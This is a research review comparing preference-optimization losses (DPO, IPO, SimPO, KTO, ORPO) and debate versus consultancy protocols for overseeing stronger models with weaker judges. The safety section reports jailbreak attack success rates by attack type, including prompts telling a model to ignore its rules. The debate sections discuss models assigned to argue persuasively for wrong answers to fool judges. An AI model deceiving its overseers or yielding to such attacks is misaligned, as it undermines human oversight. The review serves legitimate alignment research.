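DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows. Training therefore goes on widening the gap between two answers long after the model has learned which one people prefer, and this can lead to overfitting. IPO gives $h$ a target instead:

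$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target is 5. The loss reaches zero when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is $e^5$, or about 148, times its starting value. If the ratio grows further, the loss rises again.

SimPO removes the reference model and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token. Write $s_w$ for the preferred answer's score and $s_l$ for the rejected one's, so that $s_w$ is $\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ divided by the number of tokens in $y_w$. The loss is then

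$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w-s_l)-\gamma\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one. Dividing by length discourages the long answers that DPO tends to produce. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but it also leaves nothing in the loss to keep the model near its starting point.

KTO doesn't need paired answers. Each training answer is labeled good or bad, and the loss compares the answer's log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with a baseline, the model's average KL divergence from the reference. Training aims to put good answers above the baseline and bad ones below it. This suits data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where nobody compared two answers to the same prompt.

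ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training into one stage. Its loss is the SFT loss on the preferred answer plus a term that raises the odds of that answer, $\pi_\theta/(1-\pi_\theta)$, relative to the odds of the rejected one. Like SimPO, it needs no reference model.

### Twenty losses on one arithmetic test

Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each, and tested all 100 models on GSM8K. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher, including ORPO (53.9%), IPO (52.4%) and KTO (50.5%), and eight scored lower. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

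This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so the difference between DPO and an equally variable method has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Such a method would have had to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. The experiment rules out large improvements over DPO on this test, but not gains of 3 or 4 points, which many papers would present as a success.

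For 12 of the 20 losses, the runs for all five seeds ended at exactly the same training loss, a symptom of the fault that made supposedly different runs identical. It is therefore also unclear what the reported variation between those runs measures.

SimPO's poor result may come from its settings. Li writes that each variant ran with its published defaults, but the listed values for SimPO are $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) gives SimPO's usual range for $\beta$ as 2.0 to 2.5. The difference is large because SimPO uses per-token averages, which are small. At $\beta=2$, the preferred answer meets a margin of 0.5 once its average token is 1.28 times as probable as the rejected answer's. At $\beta=0.1$, it has to be 148 times as probable. Almost no pair can meet that margin, so the loss keeps pushing hard on pairs the model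 already ranks correctly. A value of 0.1 is common for DPO but has a very different effect in SimPO, so using it for every method is less fair than it looks.

### Harder problems and larger models

The main part of Li's study compared eight algorithms on GSM8K at up to four model sizes. They were SFT, four preference methods, and three versions of GRPO. SGRPO calculates its loss token by token, while GSPO and CISPO work with whole answers.

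| GSM8K score (%), strict format | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

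The five 1.5-billion-parameter models that Li tested scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH. Five equally good models, each tested on its own random set of 5,000 problems, would typically spread over about 1.5 points. Li's models were therefore effectively tied, and their different order on MATH does not count as a reversal in ranking.

The models were just as close on three tests of science questions and common sense. The six trained models that Li compared averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, and the starting model scored 59.3%. At 7 billion parameters, scores differed by up to 9.4 points on GSM8K but by at most 0.7 on the general tests. The models were all trained on GSM8K problems, so the choice of method mattered for the task they had trained on but made almost no difference on the general tests.

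SimPO's rise from last of five at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion is harder to dismiss, but it depends partly on the rule used to find answers in the responses. Under the looser rule, DPO leads at 7 billion with 85.0%, and SimPO falls to fourth with 81.0%. However, the looser rule understates how many problems SimPO solved. SimPO scores 4.9 points higher under the strict rule, and a response can pass the strict rule and fail the looser one only if it contains the right answer but the looser rule extracts a different number.

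If each model is credited with the higher of its two scores, SimPO gets 85.8%, DPO 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5% and SFT 80.3%. SimPO is then roughly level with DPO and 5.5 points ahead of SFT, so formatting explains about 4 points of its original 9.4-point lead over SFT. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT leads SimPO by 15.7 points and DPO by 5.3.

Both reversals against SFT are larger than the sampling error from the questions, but because of the seed fault, each 7-billion-parameter result effectively comes from a single training run. Those runs also used LoRA, unlike the main runs at smaller sizes. Li's check for an effect of LoRA at 3 billion parameters is not very informative, because the models followed the answer format so rarely that they scored between 7% and 18%.

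### The same test with the opposite order

The variants can also rank differently in studies that use the same test. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model on GSM8K solutions, creating the rejected answers by replacing the digits in correct reasoning steps with random ones. DPO scored 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. In Li's 20-loss experiment, the order was ORPO, IPO, KTO, DPO.

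Most of these gaps are within sampling error. With 1,319 questions, two scores in this range must differ by about 3.8 points to exceed it in an unpaired comparison. Only DPO's 4.3-point lead over KTO in *PORT* is that large, and KTO led by 0.7 points in Li's five-seed experiment. The two studies also differ in model family, size, training data and tuning, since Lahlou and colleagues tuned each method separately.

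Model size may explain much of the disagreement. At 7 billion parameters, Li found that DPO ranked first, IPO second and KTO third among these three methods under both scoring rules, the same order as in *PORT*. Both sets of runs used LoRA, so they don't show whether size or the training method is responsible. Still, the 1.5-billion-parameter results alone would mislead a reader about larger models.

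The preference data can matter more than the choice of loss. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared datasets while keeping the DPO loss and all training settings fixed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MATH scores ranged from 14.9% to 22.7% across five public datasets, a spread 14 times as large as the one between Li's five methods on that test. The best dataset also depended on the task. A code-only dataset gave the highest HumanEval score (70.7%) but the lowest instruction-following score (69.9%, against 80.4% for the best general dataset).

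### Tuning and the type of loss

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides by answer length, across the full range of settings. Papers that introduce a method often compare its best version with a baseline at default settings. The researchers trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with each method on safety and helpfulness data, then tested it on prompts from a different dataset with the same aims. A reward model scored the answers.

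At their best settings the three methods were close. SimPO's answer beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO beat SimPO on only 44.3% of prompts. Many DPO runs had barely improved on the SFT model. For a team that can do only a few training runs, SimPO was the safer choice here. Its small lead at the best settings may also reflect more chances at a lucky high score, since the grid covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own two settings and only five values of $\beta$ for DPO.

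In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) gave eight methods an equal search over learning rates and $\beta$. They also changed ORPO to follow a separate SFT stage, like the other methods. In its original one-stage form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that adjusts for answer length. The two-stage form won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. ORPO had looked weaker than DPO because of its training schedule, and its way of comparing two answers worked about as well as DPO's.

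Performance did differ between methods with pairwise losses and those with pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, which means their losses depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, however large the gap already is. On the chat test Arena-Hard, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and four pointwise methods between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference (p = 0.014). A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same separation.

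The pairwise advantage did not appear in every test. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the results on the chat tests were mixed. On summaries of Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of 500 comparisons, with a pointwise method nominally first. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training spends some of a model's capacity on shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt. On their account, the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks, and neither type of loss achieves much on very hard ones, so the difference shows only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Changing the task erased the pairwise lead but never gave pointwise methods a clear lead. Within the pairwise group, the four methods' error margins on Arena-Hard overlap, so the study gives little reason to prefer IPO, SimPO or ORPO to DPO. It did not include KTO.

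### Chat-trained models on 13 benchmarks

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, covered a wider range of tasks. They compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks using 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. CPO resembles DPO without the reference model and adds an SFT loss on the preferred answers. The preference data came from general chat, unlike the arithmetic data that Li used. These are some of the results when training began from a model that could already follow instructions:

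| | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) | Average of seven reasoning tests (%) | MT-Bench, chat (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 37.7 | 49.5 | 61.0 | 69.3 | 7.47 |
| DPO | 33.6 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 70.3 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 38.1 | 67.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 38.3 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 70.6 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 38.5 | 63.9 | 60.5 | 68.0 | 7.08 |

CPO ranks first on GSM8K, DPO on TruthfulQA and IPO on MT-Bench, and most of KTO's leads are a few tenths of a point. These results don't support Saeidi and colleagues' conclusion that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods.

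DPO ranks last on GSM8K and first on TruthfulQA. It trails KTO by 4.7 points on GSM8K, but its 1.2-point lead on TruthfulQA is effectively a tie because that benchmark has only 817 questions. It trails CPO by 4.9 points on GSM8K and leads it by 4.3 on TruthfulQA. If we treat each answer as simply right or wrong, a test for whether the ranking reverses gives a p-value of about 0.03. That would be reasonable evidence of a reversal if someone had chosen DPO, CPO and these two benchmarks beforehand, but the table offers ten pairs of methods and many pairs of benchmarks, so a p-value this low could arise by chance. The study also used a fixed $\beta$ and did not repeat the training with different seeds.

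The results also depended on whether the model had gone through SFT first. When the researchers skipped SFT and trained the raw Mistral model, DPO and IPO did worse on MT-Bench than SFT alone, while KTO and CPO did about as well as SFT. This gives developers a reason to prefer KTO or CPO if they plan to skip SFT, but the reason doesn't apply if they run SFT first.

### Safety tests

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics and chat. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest safety comparison of the variants. It trained an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model with each of 11 losses on 47,077 pairs of answers, one safer than the other. It tested the resulting models on ALERT, a large collection of harmful requests, and on a second set of about 31,000 requests disguised in four ways. Llama Guard 3, a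 model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored the responses.

Here the choice of loss made a very large difference. This table gives six of the trained models' attack success rates on the disguised requests and their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

| | Adversarial suffix (%) | Adversarial prefix (%) | Altered characters or words (%) | Jailbreak instructions (%) | All attacks (%) | IFEval (%) |
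|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.5 | 50.5 | 30.1 | 61.5 | 45.6 | 38.7 |
| ORPO | 32.2 | 38.9 | 27.2 | 36.4 | 33.1 | not listed |
| SPPO | 11.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 38.0 |
| KTO | 1.42 | 0.13 | 1.04 | 1.86 | 1.11 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 3.05 | 1.04 | 37.3 |
| IPO | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 27.4 |
| Robust DPO | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 38.7 |

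DPO and KTO are almost level overall, but which one answers more requests depends on the attack. KTO answered about twice as many as DPO when the attacker added a suffix or altered characters, while DPO answered 1.6 times as many as KTO when the prompt told the model to ignore its rules. The overall rates imply that the suffix and jailbreak sets contain about 7,000 prompts each, so both differences exceed four standard errors and would remain significant after correcting for comparisons between every pair of methods on every attack in the study. However, Alami and colleagues report only one model per method, and many of the prompts may be versions of the same underlying requests, which would make the real standard errors larger.

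Whether DPO or KTO has the lower overall attack success rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks. Jailbreak instructions make up about 23% of the benchmark. If they made up more than about 27%, and the other three attacks kept their present proportions relative to one another, KTO would have the lower rate.

The ranking of IPO and DPO also depends on whether the test measures safety or usefulness. IPO answered far fewer disguised requests than DPO but scored 9.9 points lower on IFEval. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so that gap is more than three standard errors. Robust DPO, which assumes that a certain share of the preference labels are wrong and adjusts the loss to compensate, avoided this trade-off. It matched IPO on safety and the starting model on IFEval.

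On undisguised harmful requests, ORPO raised the share of safe responses only from 64.4% to 66.4%, while DPO reached 99.3%. Yet ORPO had the highest average score of the 20 loss functions in Li's arithmetic experiment. The two setups differ too much to conclude that the test domain reversed the ranking. ORPO's safety gain may have been small because it trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, which in this dataset only have to be safer than the alternative. The one-stage schedule that lowered its results in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat tests may also have contributed. Which variant did worst also depended on the test. SPPO, a variant based on self-play, reduced toxic language the least but was much safer than ORPO on harmful requests.

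None of these safety scores penalize over-refusal. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and Alami and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous. The differences below 1% could reflect better judgment about harm or a greater readiness to refuse.

The near-tie between KTO and DPO also did not hold in another setup. In the 2026 comparison by Janiak and colleagues, models trained with DPO answered fewer harmful requests than those trained with KTO on all three prompt sets, by more than 30 points on one.

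New variants aimed at safety continue to appear. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO overfits to safety data because a model can understand one answer in a pair much better than the other. Their variant, B-DPO, adjusts how strongly training acts on each answer, and they report better safety than existing methods with competitive general abilities. Papers introducing earlier variants reported similar advantages over DPO, but many of those advantages disappeared when other researchers tuned all the methods equally.

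## On which tasks does debate help a judge more than consultancy or no help at all?

In most experiments with a weaker judge, debate has beaten the usual form of consultancy, but that form is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Debate also usually beats no help when the judge can't see the text a question is about. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, the result depends on which models debate and which model judges.

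### One question, six protocols

Suppose a judge who hasn't read a short story has to decide why its captain turns the ship around. Answer A, which is correct, is that she is running out of fuel. Answer B is that she fears a mutiny.

Judges answering alone are close to guessing without the story, and their score after reading it is a rough upper limit for the other protocols.

In debate, one strong model argues for the fuel and another for the mutiny. Both have read the story and can quote from it. They typically argue for three rounds, so each can attack the other's claims, and then the judge decides. A program usually checks each quotation against the story and marks the ones that match, which stops a debater from passing off an invented passage as real. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

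In consultancy, the judge questions a single strong model, the consultant. The experimenters assign it to argue for the fuel in half of the runs and for the mutiny in the other half. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. In open debate, one debater chooses an answer and the other has to defend the remaining one.

Many questions have no text to hide from the judge. On a mathematics problem, for example, the judge sees everything the debaters see, and a judge without help has to solve the problem.

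### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Let $t$ be the probability that the judge believes a consultant who argues for the right answer, and $f$ the probability that the judge believes one who argues for the wrong answer. Each case makes up half of the runs, so the judge's accuracy is

$$\frac{t+(1-f)}{2}$$

If a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, even if the judge could have answered 80% of the questions unaided. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, the same judge would score 88% with a consultant that chooses correctly 88% of the time. Misplaced trust is less of a problem in debate because the judge always hears someone defend the right answer.

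In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) deliberately handicapped assigned consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback. If the people who rate answers can't tell true from false, training rewards answers that merely sound true, and the model may learn to argue well for falsehoods. The baseline measures how well a judge copes with such a model, but it understates how useful a mostly honest adviser would be. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses open consultancy instead in its own experiments.

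*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes replacing accuracy with a measure of how much a protocol favors truth over lies, $\log t-\log f$, where $t$ and $f$ are the probabilities that the judge believes a truthful agent and a lying one. If $t$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.6, the measure is 0.29. If the two are equal, it is zero, no matter how often the agent is right. Consultancy did especially badly in the benchmark's trial on grade-school mathematics problems, where the agents had a calculator and the judge did not.

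### Stories the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues tested debate between people, 12 of whom belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, about science fiction stories they had not read. They were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opposing debater could have quoted.

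When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often in consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than in those where it argued for the right one (74%). It also used less than half as much evidence per round as the human debaters and often repeated quotations. The stories and protocols were the same, so the experts' skill seems to have made the difference. The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy baseline only in June.

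*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate between models on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a separate scoring step picked the most persuasive. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit. Model judges scored 48% alone, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate, compared with 92.5% for a judge that could read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging alone and reading the story. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate beat consultancy with every judge model tested. Human judges scored 60% alone, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reports gains for people but mixed results for models.

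More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This fits the formula above. Because nobody contradicts a consultant, one who is better at defending wrong answers raises $f$.

Much of debate's benefit in these experiments came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation system, accuracy fell in both protocols. When they left only the quotations, accuracy was higher than with quotations and arguments together. The judge seems to have gained more from seeing relevant parts of the story than from reading a debate about them.

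If that is the explanation, debate should help less when the judge already has all the information. Khan and colleagues found this in earlier trials in which GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten question sets. Debate did worse than the best way of asking a single model on every set except TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, also gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models on general knowledge questions. Models often conceded when they had to defend a plainly wrong answer, which complicates these results.

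### Nine tasks and four judges

The broadest test of the hidden-text explanation came in July 2024, in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The paper compared the protocols on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each, all with two possible answers.

| Type of task | Question sets | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation | The story, article or explanation |
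| Text, nothing hidden | MMLU (general knowledge); TruthfulQA; PrOntoQA (logic); GPQA; GSM8K (mathematics, with solutions written as code) | Nothing |
| Images and text | MMMU (college-level questions) | Nothing |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the only one that could read images. Kenton and colleagues prompted the models to debate without training them for it, whereas *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters.

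Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task. The evidence is weakest for images, where there was only one task and one judge. The paper's main text calls consultancy significantly worse there, but an appendix says the p-values were low except on the image task.

The comparison with a judge who answers alone, without the hidden text, is less uniform:

| Judge | Hidden text | Text, nothing hidden | Images and text |
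|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, debate beats answering alone on hidden-text tasks but does worse on text tasks with nothing hidden. The debaters and the judge are the same in both domains, but the judge's ability to answer without help differs. Without the story, it has to guess at a question about a character's motives, so almost any evidence is useful. It can often solve a mathematics problem itself, and a debate then gives it a well-argued case for the wrong answer. Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text.

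Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. On text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 and hurt Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to follow the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from copies of itself. If they are right, the two judges of intermediate strength are the best guide to how debate would work with a weaker overseer, and they showed a small benefit or none. GPT-3.5's benefit is uncertain because its p-value of 0.037 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four judges.

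Results for single tasks are imprecise. With 128 questions per task, two scores near 75% must differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison before the difference is larger than chance would explain. Pooling the five text tasks with nothing hidden reduces that to about 5 points.

Changing the details of the protocol made little difference. One round worked about as well as three, and picking the most persuasive of four arguments did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict did not help and sometimes hurt.

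Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use it. In 6 of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had found a reading that supported the wrong answer.

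### When the stronger model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues then used their existing transcripts to compare open consultancy with open debate. They kept only the consultancies in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had argued for the answer it gave when asked directly. They left the debates unchanged and treated the debater defending that answer as the one who had chosen which side to argue.

Gemini chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. On hidden-text tasks, judges were now more accurate with consultancy than with debate, whereas with assigned answers they had been more accurate with debate. The questions, models and debates were the same, so this reversal came entirely from leaving out the consultancies in which the consultant defended an answer it would have rejected. On the other tasks, the strongest judge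 did about equally well with either protocol, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

Accuracy alone doesn't show an important difference between open consultancy and open debate, though. Judges in open consultancy tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected far more of the wrong ones. If developers use the judge's verdicts as training rewards, a judge who believes everything trains the stronger model to repeat its mistakes.

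Which protocol is more accurate depends on how often the stronger model is right. In an invented example, judges accept 95% of right answers and reject 10% of wrong ones after consultancy, compared with 85% and 45% after debate. If the stronger model is right 88% of the time, consultancy gives an accuracy of 84.8% and debate 80.2%. Consultancy leads by 10 points on questions the model gets right and debate by 35 points on those it gets wrong, so debate is more accurate when the model is right less than 35/45, or 78%, of the time. A weaker judge would normally need the most help on questions where the stronger model is often wrong, and debate is also more likely to be the more accurate protocol on those questions.

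### Expert questions with nothing hidden

Debate can still fail on very hard questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that most positive results for debate come from experiments that hide a text from the judge, and that this is a poor way to simulate a lack of expertise. They tested weak judges on three sets of expert-level questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam) and gave them all the information the debaters had. After standard debates, the judges were right 49.2% of the time. Choosing at random between the debaters' two answers, one of which was correct, would have scored 50%.

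In their alternative, each model looks for the claim on which the models' disagreement depends, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method.

A simplified version of their theoretical argument explains how this can happen. After a debate, a judge who knows nothing about the subject chooses at random and is right half the time. In the cooperative version, let $c$ be the probability that both models end up with the right answer and $w$ the probability that both end up with the wrong one. If the judge accepts any agreement and otherwise guesses, the accuracy is

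$$c+\frac{1-c-w}{2}=\frac12+\frac{c-w}{2}$$

Cooperation therefore beats debate for this judge whenever the models agree on the right answer more often than on a wrong one. But Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the right answer. Two models trying to mislead the judge could agree on a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that cooperation is safer than debate when the models are dishonest.

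### Code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found large gains for a milder form of debate with nothing hidden. A proposer model solves a problem. A critic then decides whether it agrees and explains why, and the two exchange further arguments. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, so this baseline doesn't have the handicap of assigned consultancy.

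The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of the solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60% but its macro-F1 is only 37.5%. In the "solution only" column below, the judge sees the proposer's solution without any further argument.

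| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
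| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

Debate produced gains of 14.0 to 15.7 points with three pairings and no detectable gain with the other two. All three code pairings worked on the same dataset, but only one of them benefited, so the domain alone can't explain when debate helps.

The size of the gains depends on the score used. In plain accuracy, which the researchers calculated later, debate's three significant leads remain statistically significant, at 7.6 percentage points on code and 10.8 and 10.9 on logic. With these pairings, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often after debate than after consultancy. Kenton and colleagues saw the same strength in open debate.

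The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. Removing the later exchanges left the scores almost unchanged, so a single independent review worked about as well as a full debate. Adding a second consultant to give more argument from the proposer's side instead raised macro-F1 by only 2 points with the larger Qwen models, which is within sampling error.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

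Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims, for example by working through a test case, and not just summarize them.

The three pairings that benefited met both conditions, and the other two met neither. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. In a review of sampled transcripts with correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The smaller Qwen judge had done so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. The three judges that benefited had checked the solution in at least 91% of debates.

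This is a plausible hypothesis drawn from five cases. If the gap between critic and judge had no effect, the two unsuccessful pairings would still have the two smallest gaps one time in ten. The two conditions also rose and fell together, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. In every pairing, the debaters and judge came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots.

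Later figures from the researchers cast some doubt on the part about checking. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, since critics make more mistakes on those, but it also suggests the judge often just followed the critic.

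An experiment that changed only the judge provides better evidence for the claim about the critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pairing's code transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. They also tried a simpler prompt without the original instructions to distrust the proposer and construct an independent check.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
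| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 1.9, which is no longer statistically significant, although the problems and solutions were the same. Debate's score hardly changed; the lead shrank because the judge got better at assessing solutions without a critic, as the hypothesis predicts. About half of the original lead came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at consultancy, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. But the simpler prompt isn't better in general, since it lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every protocol.

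### Mathematics, added in June 2026

Elasky and colleagues left out mathematics at first because the available tests graded only the final number. In pilot debates, a critic endorsed a confident derivation that led to a wrong answer. In another case, the final number was right but the critic had accepted a crucial step without checking it, so a judge who objected to that step would have counted as mistaken.

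In June 2026 the team added a mathematics setting anyway, with three sets of competition problems and corrected answers for one of them. It used the same three pairings as the code experiments, on 721 to 745 problems each. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
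| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy with the larger Qwen models and with gpt-oss. Its 3.4-point lead with the smaller Qwen pairing is weaker evidence, because the gain in plain accuracy was not significant. The gpt-oss models gained nothing detectable from debate on code, so whether debate helps depends on the combination of models and task. With gpt-oss, debate led in one domain and tied in the other, so the ranking did not reverse.

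Debate's gains look much smaller when compared with the "solution only" column. In all three pairings, the judge did 7 to 11 points worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. With gpt-oss, the judge did only as well after a debate as with the solution alone, and with the smaller Qwen models it did 5 points worse. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with debate, by about 5 points.

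## Does debate still look better with human judges or when models are trained on it?

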